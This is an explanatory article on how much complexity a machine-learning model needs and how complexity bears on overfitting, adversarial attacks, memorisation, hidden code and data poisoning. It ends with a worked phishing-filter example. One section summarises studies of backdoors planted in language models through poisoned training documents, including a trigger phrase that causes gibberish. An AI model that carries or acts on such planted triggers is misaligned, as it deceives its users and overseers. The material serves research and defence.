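# How complex a machine-learning model should be, and how complexity affects its robustness

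## What model complexity is and how models fail

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program extracts a rule from examples, so no person has to write it. The result is a model, a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns an output, such as a label or a probability of default. Some models are simple, like a credit score that adds up five weighted numbers. Others, like the neural networks behind chatbots, pass their inputs through many layers of arithmetic with billions of adjustable values. A model's complexity is how intricate a relation it expresses between input and output.

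Anyone who builds or buys a model has to decide how much complexity the task needs. A model that is too simple misses real structure in the data, and one that is too complex can fit accidental patterns as if they were real. A further common claim is that excess complexity makes models brittle and easy to attack. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Machine learning principles* include the goal that a model's complexity should be "justified for meeting your performance requirements", and warn that a model with too much capacity for its dataset may perform well and still be more open to exploitation. The claim holds in some settings but not others, and distinguishing them requires a fair amount of vocabulary.

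### Training and data

In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer, called its label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides the life of a supervised model into a training stage, in which an algorithm fits the model to labelled examples, and a deployment stage, in which the model makes predictions on new inputs. The task is classification if the answer is one of a fixed set of labels (spam or not spam), and regression if it is a number on a continuous scale (the price of a house).

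Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The algorithm compares the model's outputs with the labels, computes a score for the mismatch, called the loss, and changes the parameters to reduce it. A straight line *a* + *bx* has two parameters, and a formula gives their best values in one step. For a neural network, the algorithm makes many small adjustments, often millions.

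A low loss on the training examples proves little, because a lookup table of the right answers would score perfectly on them. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training. They use some of these as validation data, to choose a model (for instance, how many layers it should have), and others as test data, to evaluate the final choice. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act makes the same division, with training data used to fit the learnable parameters, validation data to tune everything else, and testing data to evaluate the system independently before it goes on the market. If a developer tries fifty models and keeps the one with the best validation score, that score is partly due to luck, so the model needs to be evaluated on fresh test data.

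The generalisation gap is a model's error on new data minus its error on the training data. A model that gets 2% of its training examples wrong and 9% of its test examples wrong has a gap of seven percentage points.

### Capacity and four measures of complexity

Capacity is the range of relations that a type of model could learn, and its architecture and size set that range. A particular trained model can be much less complex than its capacity allows. *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with the formula *ax*² + *bx* + *c*. Its capacity is quadratic, since no choice of the three parameters gives anything more complex than a parabola. But if training sets *a* to zero, the trained model is a straight line.

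The parameter count is the most common and the crudest measure of complexity. It is easy to obtain and tracks the memory and computation a model needs reasonably well. It is a much weaker guide to what a trained model does, because it does not depend on the values that training gave the parameters.

For some models, it makes more sense to count depth or rules. A decision tree reaches its answer through a chain of questions. Hu and colleagues give two accepted measures of its complexity, which are the number of leaves, or end points of the chains, and the depth, or the largest number of questions any input can meet. Each leaf amounts to one rule, such as "if income is above 30,000 and there are no missed payments, approve". A tree of yes/no questions with a depth of three has at most eight such rules. A neural network's depth is its number of layers, which measures something different from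 a tree's depth. Hu and colleagues warn that complexity measures for different model types usually can't be compared directly.

The effective number of parameters measures how much freedom a fitted model uses. One definition takes each training example, changes its observed answer slightly, refits the model, and divides the change in the model's prediction for that example by the change in the answer. The effective number is the sum of these ratios over all examples. It is zero for a model that ignores the data and *n* for a model that reproduces every answer, where *n* is the number of training examples. For ordinary linear regression with fewer parameters than examples, it equals the parameter count. It also applies to models without a meaningful parameter count, such as a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts by averaging the answers of the *k* most similar training examples. *A U-turn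 on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) gives the effective number for this model as *n*/*k*, which is 20 for 100 examples and *k* = 5.

A network's effective number of parameters can be far below its raw count, depending on the data and the training method. In *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, Zhou and Landsittel (2026) trained small neural networks on 200 examples whose yes/no answers were random and unrelated to the inputs, so any fit was a fit to noise. A network with two inputs and ten hidden units (the intermediate nodes of the calculation) has 41 parameters. When both inputs were yes/no values, it used about 3.7 effective parameters, because two such inputs allow only four combinations and therefore at most four different predictions, whatever the network's size. With continuous inputs, the same network used about 39. Making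 weight decay, a penalty during training on large parameter values, ten times stronger reduced that number to 6.6.

The effective number depends on the method used to estimate it. When Zhou and Landsittel estimated it from performance on left-out data, they got 57 for the continuous-input network, which is more than the network's parameter count. With eight continuous inputs, the network has 101 parameters, and even the sensitivity method gave 178. It is safest to compare estimates that come from the same method.

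Description length is a way to measure complexity that comes from the theory of data compression. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) describes the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest description of them. In the simplest version, the length of the description is *L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*), where *L*(*M*) is the number of bits needed to write down the model *M*, and *L*(*D* | *M*) is the number needed to write down the data *D* once the model is known. *L*(*M*) measures the model's complexity. *L*(*D* | *M*) grows when the model fits badly, because correcting its errors takes more bits.

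A model can have many parameters but a short description. For example, a network with a million parameters, all but a thousand of them zero, can be described by listing the thousand nonzero ones. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses the size of a model's compressed file as a practical substitute for description length, and by that standard some very large networks are fairly simple. The weakness of description length is that it depends on the encoding scheme. As *Beyond linear regression* (2022) points out, someone has to specify the scheme first, and a different scheme can change which model has the shorter description.

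### Underfitting and overfitting

Suppose the true relation between two quantities is *y* = *x*, and measuring *y* with a little error at *x* = 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives 0.2, 0.8, 2.3 and 2.9. The least-squares line, which is the line with the smallest total squared error on these points, is *y* = 0.11 + 0.96*x*, and it misses each point slightly. The cubic *y* = 0.2 − 0.45*x* + 1.35*x*² − 0.3*x*³ passes through all four exactly.

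The cubic fits the training data better than the line does. At *x* = 1.5, both predict 1.55, against a true value of 1.5. Their predictions stay within 0.34 of each other between 0 and 3, so a handful of held-out measurements from that range could easily fail to distinguish them. This close agreement within the range of the data can hide a model's brittleness outside it. At *x* = 4, the line predicts 3.95 and the cubic 0.8. At *x* = 5, the line predicts 4.91 and the cubic −5.8.

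The cubic overfits because it has fitted noise in the training data, which makes it perform worse on new data. A model underfits when it misses real structure because it is too simple or too little trained. Here, a model that ignores *x* and always predicts 1.55, the average of the four measurements, underfits.

Statisticians explain both faults with a decomposition of squared error, which *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) traces to a 1992 paper by Geman and colleagues. Imagine repeating the whole exercise many times, with fresh measurement errors each time. Let *f*(*x*) be the true value at some input, *f̂*(*x*) the prediction of the model from one repetition, *f̄*(*x*) the average prediction over all repetitions, and *σ*² the variance of the noise in a single measurement. Then

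expected squared error = [*f̄*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)]² + average of [*f̂*(*x*) − *f̄*(*x*)]² + *σ*²

or, in words, squared bias plus variance plus noise. To derive it, split the error on a new measurement *y* into three pieces, (*y* − *f*) + (*f* − *f̄*) + (*f̄* − *f̂*), then square the sum and take the average. The cross terms vanish, because the new noise averages to zero independently of the training data and *f̂* averages to *f̄*. Bias is the error that remains even after averaging over endless training sets. Variance is the part that comes from having only one. No choice of model removes the noise.

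Each prediction from the three models above is a weighted sum of the four measurements. Curth and colleagues note that, for all methods of this kind, the variance of a prediction is *σ*² times the sum of the squared weights. At *x* = 5, the weights are −0.8, −0.1, 0.6 and 1.3 for the line, and −4, 15, −20 and 10 for the cubic. An error of 0.1 in the third measurement therefore changes the line's prediction by 0.06 and the cubic's by 2.

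| Model | Parameters | Mean squared training error | Prediction at *x* = 5 (truth: 5) | Squared bias at *x* = 5 | Variance at *x* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1.19 | 1.55 | 12.25 | 0.25*σ*² |
| Line | 2 | 0.04 | 4.91 | 0 | 2.7*σ*² |
| Cubic | 4 | 0 | −5.8 | 0 | 741*σ*² |

The cubic has no bias, so its predictions at *x* = 5 would be exactly right when averaged over endless repetitions, but a single fit to four measurements can still be far off. Its variance becomes very large only outside the range of the data. In the middle of the data, at *x* = 1.5, the variance is a harmless 0.64*σ*², compared with 0.25*σ*² for the line.

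A model is too complex only relative to a task and an amount of data, so a cubic is not too complex in itself. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) gives an example where the data come from a cubic relation with some noise added. A cubic is the right model for these data, and a polynomial of degree eight overfits them.

The textbook picture generalises from cases like these. As capacity grows, bias falls and variance rises, so error on new data follows a U-shaped curve, with underfitting on the left and overfitting on the right. This is a good first guide, but *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that splitting error into bias and variance terms does not prove that lowering one must raise the other. It adds that the split is specific to squared error and does not hold for the usual measures of classification error.

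Very large models are the most obvious problem for the U. The cubic interpolates, meaning that it fits every training example exactly, including the noise, and its four parameters are just enough to fit four points. A polynomial of degree ten would be overparameterised, meaning that it has more parameters than an exact fit needs, so infinitely many settings of them fit the data exactly. Its predictions on new data then depend on which setting the training method picks. Wilson describes a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of *x*. When the data lie on a straight line, training produces that line, although the model can represent far more irregular curves. Large neural networks often interpolate and still predict well, and their error on new data can even fall a second time as they grow, a pattern known as double descent.

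### Changed conditions and attacks

The step from inputs between 0 and 3 to an input of 5 is a small example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) describes a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine, so that the images look different although the patients are the same. A model is brittle if it performs much worse when inputs differ modestly from its training data, with or without an attacker, as the cubic does here but the line does not.

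An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a model make a mistake. For example, an attacker might change the pixels in a photo of a stop sign by amounts too small to see, so that a classifier labels it a speed limit sign.

Three percentages used to describe a classifier's performance are easy to confuse. If a model labels 90 of 100 unaltered photographs correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. If an attacker then turns 36 of those 90 correct answers into errors, the attack success rate is 36 out of 90, or 40%. The model still labels 54 of the 100 photographs correctly, so its robust accuracy is 54%. A worse model might have a clean accuracy of 60% and lose only 6 of its 60 correct answers to an attack. The attack success rate would then be only 10%, but the robust accuracy would still be 54%. A low attack success rate can simply mean that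 the model had few correct answers before the attack.

A model's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input. For the line it is 0.96, so a shift of 0.1 in *x* never moves the prediction by more than 0.096. For the cubic it is about 1.6 between 0 and 3, but 9.45 between 0 and 5. A small constant limits how far an attacker can move the prediction by slightly altering the input.

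Adversarial training trains a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. For each training photograph of a stop sign, an algorithm searches for an altered version on which the model does especially badly, then adjusts the parameters so that the model labels that version "stop sign" too. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a standard search method, projected gradient descent, which changes the image in repeated steps, each chosen to raise the loss, and keeps the total change within a fixed limit.

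Brittleness and adversarial vulnerability are different properties. Rain on a camera lens alters an image a great deal, but the change isn't chosen to fool the model. An attacker may alter the image very little, but can search for the most damaging change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues on these grounds that training against small, bounded perturbations is not enough, and that lighting, weather and camera defects need separate methods. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) supports an earlier finding that adversarial training can even make a model more brittle, reducing its robustness to distribution shift.

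The AI Act also separates the two. Paragraph 4 of *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults, while paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples. Nolte and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both properties, whereas the Act reserves it for unintended causes and puts attacks under "cybersecurity". A supplier who calls a model "robust" may therefore mean either one, so a buyer has to ask which changes to the input the supplier tested.

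## Why the simpler of two equally accurate models may be preferable

Suppose a lender has two models that predict loan defaults equally well on the same test data. One is a list of three rules and the other is a neural network with a million parameters. Most people would choose the rules, and they could give statistical, practical and security reasons. Those reasons depend on different measures of complexity, so a model can be the simpler one for one purpose but not for another. For example, the amount of code that could be hidden in a model file depends on the number of parameters, while the risk of overfitting depends more on how much freedom the fitted model uses.

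### Occam's razor and lucky fits

Occam's razor is the maxim that an explanation should assume no more than it needs. In machine learning, a fairly exact argument for it rests on counting. A model that gets 20% of new inputs wrong has a chance of 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion, of getting 100 random training examples all right by luck. If a developer searches through *N* models that are this bad or worse, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is at most *N* times as large. Only about a million models can be described in exactly 20 bits, so for them the chance is at most about 1 in 4,700. With 40 bits there can be about a trillion models, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of 224, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

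So a perfect fit is good evidence for a model from the short list and weak evidence for one from the long list, because the guarantee depends on the length of the list. A million intricate models would get the same guarantee as a million simple ones, provided the developer wrote the list down before seeing the data. Limiting models to short descriptions is a convenient way to fix a short list in advance, and the calculation doesn't assume that the world is simple.

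The minimum description length principle also favors the simpler model, since it selects the model with the shorter description when two fit the data equally well. A difference of a few bits is not a good reason to choose one over the other, though, because it may come from the encoding scheme.

Lower variance is a separate benefit, and it is why the line fitted to four measurements was much more reliable than the cubic at *x* = 5. The line was also right on average, but only because the true relation was a line. If the true relation had been a curve, the line's predictions would have been just as stable but wrong on average.

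How much simplicity should count as evidence depends on what else the developer knows. If two models both score 90% on 100,000 fresh test examples, they are about equally good on inputs of that kind, and knowing which one is simpler adds almost no further evidence. If they both score 90% on 200 examples, each score has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the tie is weak evidence that they are equally good, and simplicity is a reasonable way to choose between them.

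Simplicity is much weaker evidence about how the data were generated. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, discusses a case that the statistician Leo Breiman imagined in 2001, in which two statisticians fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the usual checks but give conflicting pictures of the underlying mechanism. The fit doesn't show which picture is right, so choosing the simpler model is a matter of convenience. Rudin recommends separate methods for questions about causes.

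### Models that people can check

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for preferring simple models because people can inspect them, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She calls a model interpretable if its form makes it useful to someone or fits what experts know about the subject, such as a rule that more missed payments never lower the predicted risk. The usual alternative is to train a black box, a model that people can't follow, and then build a second model to explain it.

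Rudin objects that a separate explanation of a black-box model can't be fully faithful to it, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. One that matches 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%. Even a close match can mislead, because the explanation may rely on different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear approximation of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so an approximation can use race even if COMPAS does not, and outsiders can't check because the model is secret.

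Rudin compares COMPAS with a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes and predicts rearrest equally well. Anyone who reads the three rules can see that they leave out how serious the current charge is. COMPAS leaves it out too, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know this.

Inspecting a model can also lead to better accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated, and fixing those improved the predictions significantly. Comparing models on a fixed dataset does not measure this benefit.

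This argument is strong for people who build and audit models, but the evidence is much less encouraging for people who use the predictions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports randomised experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model had either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its prediction. Everyone saw the same predictions.

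People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely. In the first experiment, people who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model when it badly overpriced two unusual apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The likely cause is information overload, because the difference almost disappeared when the screen pointed out that these apartments were unusual. The participants were laypeople pricing apartments, not auditors, so the result doesn't undermine most of Rudin's argument. But a buyer can't assume that people who use a readable model will catch its mistakes.

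A large model can be inspectable too. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a large pre-trained network for tables of data whose new final step makes every prediction a weighted average of training labels. A user can see which training cases influenced a prediction and by how much. The modified network's accuracy over 55 datasets was 82.88%, within 0.2% of the original network. The user still can't easily follow how the network computes the weights, so inspection is more limited than with a model of three rules.

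### Why a simple model of equal accuracy often exists

Preferring simpler models is of little use if every simple model is less accurate. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) offers a way to judge when a simple and accurate model is likely to exist. It starts from the observation that many datasets have many different models with almost the same accuracy, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect.

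The Rashomon set contains every model *f* of a given type whose training error is within a chosen margin *θ* of the best one:

*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(best) + *θ*

If the best decision tree of a certain depth has an error of 10% and the tolerance *θ* is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains all trees of that depth with an error of up to 11%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models of that type that are in the set. A large set is likely to contain a simple model, because simple functions can often approximate complex ones. For instance, a wiggly polynomial usually has smoother polynomials of a lower degree near it. If all polynomials within some distance of the wiggly one are nearly as accurate, the smoother ones within that distance are too.

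Semenova and colleagues made models step by step more complex on 52 public datasets. In all 52, the training error first fell while the Rashomon ratio grew or stayed about the same. Then the error levelled off and the ratio dropped. The turning point was often a good choice of complexity. As a quick check, they suggest running several standard algorithms of different kinds. If all perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and it is worth searching for a simple model.

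Noise is a large part of why so many good models exist. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains this for classification in four steps.

1. Noise in the labels makes a model's measured error more variable. Suppose a model errs on 10% of inputs, and chance then flips 20% of the labels. Its error rate rises to 26%. The variance of a yes/no outcome with probability *e* is *e*(1 − *e*), so the variance of the error on a single example rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.
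2. Higher variance widens the possible gap between training error and error on new data. In their bound, the main term grows with the square root of the variance, so in this example it grows by nearly half.
3. The developer sees the gap on validation data and switches to simpler models. When the team added label noise to four real datasets, validation favoured shallower decision trees.
4. Good models make up a larger share of a simpler type. Extending trees by one more level creates many more bad trees than good ones. The team computed Rashomon ratios for 19 datasets, and the ratios fell as the trees became deeper or the linear models used more inputs.

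The developer ends up with a simple type of model that does at least as well on new data as the complex type did. Many models of this type perform well, and some may be simpler still. This argument makes a simple and accurate model likely, but it doesn't prove that one exists for any particular dataset. Semenova and colleagues say that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

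Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime within two years, where the outcome is partly a matter of chance and no model can predict it perfectly. She accepts that very complex networks dominate vision and language, which she counts as non-noisy problems, where chance plays no part in the answer, such as whether a photograph shows a chair. But she claims that these networks have made no comparable difference on noisy problems. She also defines simplicity broadly, to include optimised decision trees and generalised additive models, which add up one curve for each input. A linear model would often be too simple. The risk of reoffending, for example, falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line can't fit.

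Broader comparisons mostly support her on tabular data, with exceptions. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, though the remaining gap matters a lot in some applications. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Additive models and methods that search for a formula did best at predicting numbers. For classification, there was no stable ranking, and a dataset's properties did not predict which method would do best. A developer who finds one simple classifier worse than a neural network therefore hasn't shown that all simple models would be worse on that task. However, *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network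 with interpretable features that beat standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested, so choosing a standard simple model there would have meant worse predictions.

The Rashomon effect also weakens the idea that two models with equal scores are interchangeable. Two yes/no classifiers that are each right about 90 of the same 100 people can still disagree on as many as 20 of them. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes such disagreement between equally good models as predictive multiplicity. Even with an equal overall score, the simpler model may treat one group worse than the complex model does, or fail sooner when conditions change.

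### Memorised training data

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns about excess capacity because a model with too much capacity may memorise more of its training data, gives attackers more room to hide malicious code, and may behave unreliably over a larger share of the possible inputs.

Memorisation matters because an attacker may be able to recover the training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in that data. If all the patients in the training data had the same disease, membership alone reveals a patient's diagnosis. A simple attack checks whether the model's loss on the record is unusually low, since training lowers the loss on training examples faster than on others. Researchers measure success as the share of training records the attacker correctly identifies minus the share of other records the attacker wrongly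 flags.

Models with more parameters tend to reveal more about their training data. Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *Parameters or Privacy*, proved that vulnerability to membership inference grows with the number of parameters in one kind of overparameterised linear regression. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a review, reports that larger language models retain more training data, memorise it faster and are more vulnerable to extraction. Models seldom memorise text that appears only rarely in that data, so repetition matters as well as size.

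The best estimate of how much language models memorise comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*. They measure memorisation of a text by how much further it can be compressed with the model than with general knowledge of language alone. To measure capacity, they trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so anything a model retained was memorised. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on real text memorised until they reached capacity, and as the dataset grew further, they memorised less of it and learned more general patterns.

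These results fit the NCSC's wording, which refers to capacity too high for the dataset. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. If it were trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be one bit for every 520 tokens. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern language models have too much training data for reliable membership inference on an average example, but this prediction does not apply to a text that appears many times in the data.

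Two newer results suggest that model size is blamed too much for memorisation. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) separates text a model memorised from text it can reproduce because the text is common or has near-duplicates. Larger models reproduced more of both kinds, but the memorised share generally fell. *TRAP* (2026) studied fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) in models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. When the training recipe was the same, size had little effect on how much the models memorised and mostly changed how fast they did it.

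Training choices can reverse the relation between a model's size and its privacy. In *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2022) confirmed that adding parameters improves accuracy but reduces privacy, then varied the amount of regularisation, which means restraints on training such as weight decay or stopping early. With the right amount, a wider network was both more accurate and harder to attack than a narrow one. This depends on the setting, since *Parameters or Privacy* found that a weight penalty increased vulnerability in its linear model. Memorisation is the best supported of the NCSC's three dangers, but a developer who cares about privacy should run a membership inference attack on the trained models rather than judge them by size.

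### Hidden code and unreliable regions

A model file consists mostly of numbers, and a large model usually works about as well if some of them change slightly. An attacker who controls the file can therefore alter them to store other data, including malicious code. More parameters leave more room for hidden data, so the parameter count, though crude, is the right measure of complexity here. The hidden code does nothing until another program extracts and runs it, and some file formats can also carry code that runs as soon as a user opens the file, whatever the model's size. Choosing a smaller model is therefore a weaker defence than getting pre-trained models from reputable sources and scanning the files, both of which the NCSC recommends. Pruning, which removes unneeded parameters after training, reduces the room for hidden data, but the NCSC warns that it can affect performance and that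 most of the work on it is academic.

The danger of unreliable behaviour arises when the training data do not adequately cover the possible inputs, which is usually the case. With 20 yes/no inputs there are about a million combinations, and 10,000 examples cover at most 1% of them. For the rest, the prediction depends on how the model fills the gaps, and a flexible model can fill them in more ways. There is recent evidence that large gaps exist in practice. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) cites work by Salvatore and colleagues on the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a concept. This set can have far more dimensions than the set that people would recognise as the concept, which leaves room for many confident mistakes.

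That result is about networks and human perception, and it does not show that a bigger network has worse gaps than a smaller one. A simple model isn't safe in the gaps either. A linear model extends the same trend forever, which can be badly wrong, but its advantage is that a reader can see what it will predict there.

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning is an attack in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. The NCSC doesn't list it among its three dangers of excess capacity, but a model's size may also affect how well poisoning works. A larger model might learn the planted examples more easily, or its larger training set might dilute them.

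*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that model size and the amount of clean training data had little effect on how many planted documents an attack needed. The researchers trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The planted documents were meant to teach a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase, which in this case was writing gibberish. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Halving or doubling the clean data for the two smaller sizes also made little difference.

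The study tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so the number needed could still vary somewhat between sizes. And gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour. The evidence on other kinds of poisoning is mixed:

- *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues in which larger models learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more readily, and hidden behaviours were harder to remove from them.
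- Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They held the poisoned share of the data fixed, not the number of documents. The bias was about equally strong in models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After further training on clean conversations, the smallest model kept about 40% of it, and a model with 709 million parameters kept under 15%.
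- Halder and colleagues used random poisoning, which damages a model's general quality. They found that the damage grows roughly as *Cε*ᵃ, where *ε* is the poisoned share, and that both *C* and *a* were higher for larger models at a comparable stage of training. A higher *C* means more damage, but a higher *a* means that the damage shrinks faster as the poisoned share falls, so larger models are not simply more fragile.

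An attacker needs the same number of poisoned documents for a small model as for a large one, so protection against poisoning is not a good reason to choose a small model. Large training sets are a practical worry, though, because it is easier to slip 250 documents into a huge web collection than into a small one that someone has checked. A buyer can therefore judge the risk better from the source of the data than from the size of the model.

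### Cost and upkeep

A model made of three rules fits on an index card, while a language model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 32 gigabytes and costs far more to run. Simpler models are also easier to maintain. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs for each person, which, as Rudin points out, gives the staff who enter them many chances to make typing errors. If 1% of entries were wrong and the errors were independent, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one mistake, compared with about 2% for a model with two inputs. Such errors have sometimes determined decisions about bail. Using a separate model to explain a black box also gives its owner two models to troubleshoot.

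A simpler model can take more time or money to develop. Billa and colleagues found that methods that explicitly search for the sparsest model take significantly longer to train than standard ones, which they call an "interpretability tax". The extra time is often manageable, since according to Rudin, current algorithms find accurate, sparse decision trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. The skilled people needed to build a good simple model may be more expensive than the training. A company without them may pay less to rent a large model than to develop a small one. The NCSC says that using an external model avoids many of the costs of building a large one, but warns that attackers can develop an attack on the shared base model and use it against everyone who builds on it.

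## Setting the requirement and choosing which models to try

Suppose a simple model gets 4% of new cases wrong and a much larger one gets 2% wrong. The simple model is complex enough if the task can tolerate a 5% error rate, but not if it can tolerate only 3%. So a team can't judge whether a model is complex enough until it has written down what the task requires. It is best to do this before looking at any candidates, because after seeing a large model reach 2%, the team can easily start to treat 2% as the requirement.

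A complete requirement includes the highest acceptable error, the lowest acceptable robustness, the conditions of use, and any limits on cost and on how hard the model may be to inspect. The highest acceptable error must refer to a particular mix of cases. If 2% of a company's email is phishing (fraudulent messages that try to obtain passwords or money), a filter that lets everything through is wrong only 2% of the time. The lowest acceptable robustness must specify what the attacker may do, since it is much easier to get past a filter by rewriting a whole email than by changing five words.

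A fair test of a model depends on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID* (2026), a comparison of models on tables of data, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who work with the same transaction records. Alice looks for fraud among past transactions, so she can test a model on a random sample of them. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he has to test on transactions that came after all the training data, because a random sample could make his model look better than it is. A phishing filter likewise has to be tested on messages that came after all its training data.

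Limits on cost and inspection can rule out candidate models before anyone trains them. Wang and Brorsson (2026) point out in *Rethinking Scale* that privacy rules restrict what financial firms can send to outside models, and that smaller firms, such as regional banks, can't afford to run large models themselves. In practice, this leaves them with language models of fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

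### A phishing filter with five candidates

An invented company wants a phishing filter and has 20,000 labelled emails, half of them phishing. It requires an error rate of at most 3% and an attack success rate of at most 20%. The attacker may change up to five words in each phishing email, and only phishing emails count towards the attack success rate. The company sets no fixed limits on cost or ease of inspection, but will use both to choose between models that meet the two requirements.

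The two percentages together imply a minimum level of protection. An error rate of 3% on 20,000 emails is 600 errors. In the worst case, all 600 are missed phishing emails, so the filter catches 9,400 of the 10,000. An attack success rate of 20% lets another 1,880 through, so the filter still catches 7,520, or about 75%. If the company can't accept catching only 75% of phishing emails under attack, it should tighten the requirement now.

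The company picks five candidates:

| Candidate | Type | Parameters | Parameters per labelled email |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Logistic regression on 10,000 words | About 10,000 | 0.5 |
| B | Boosted trees: 300 trees with up to 8 leaves each | About 4,500 | 0.2 |
| C | Neural network trained only on the emails | 7 million | 350 |
| D | Language model | 400 million | 20,000 |
| E | Language model | 12 billion | 600,000 |

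Logistic regression gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in an email, and converts the sum into a probability of phishing. Boosted trees are small decision trees trained one after another, each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. D and E have already learned from large amounts of general text, and the company fine-tunes them on its emails. Most of what D and E contain did not come from these emails, so the last column is a poor guide to the risk of overfitting. It is a better guide to how much space each model needs. At four bytes per parameter, C takes up 28 megabytes and E 48 gigabytes.

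### Starting small or starting large

Two guides give opposite advice about the order in which to try models. The National Cyber Security Centre recommends a bottom-up search, which starts with classical and highly interpretable methods where possible and doesn't favour the latest algorithms. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* covers agents, which are systems in which a language model decides which steps to take and uses tools to carry them out. It recommends building a prototype with the most capable model for every task to establish a performance baseline, then swapping in smaller models to see whether the results are still acceptable.

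OpenAI has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells access to large models, but there is also a good reason for it. Success with the most capable model shows that the task can be done, whereas a small model's failure could mean that the model is too weak, the labels are wrong or the task is impossible.

The main risk of a bottom-up search is giving up too early. Candidate A adds up separate word weights, so it can't learn that "urgent" and "invoice" are much more suspicious together than the sum of their weights indicates. A team that tries only A and B and sees both fail might spend months collecting more emails when C or D would have passed with the existing ones. A team that stops at the first model that passes also never learns how much better a larger one would have been, which matters mainly if someone set the requirement carelessly.

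A top-down search can miss the simplest candidates. OpenAI's guide recommends replacing large language models with smaller ones, so a team that follows it might go from E to D and never try A or B. Before it discusses models, the guide does warn that a fixed set of rules may be enough for a task that doesn't involve difficult judgements, unwieldy rules or unstructured text. The team might also treat E's score as the requirement and reject a small model that is good enough. The guide's three principles for choosing a model cover only accuracy, cost and latency (the time a model takes to respond), so the team has to add attack tests itself.

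The two orders can also lead to different choices. Suppose five models are ranked from smallest to largest, and only the second, fourth and fifth meet the requirement. A bottom-up search rejects the first and stops at the second. A top-down search starts at the fifth and settles on the fourth, because the third fails. This can easily happen when the models are of different types, because a bigger model of one type isn't always better than a smaller model of another.

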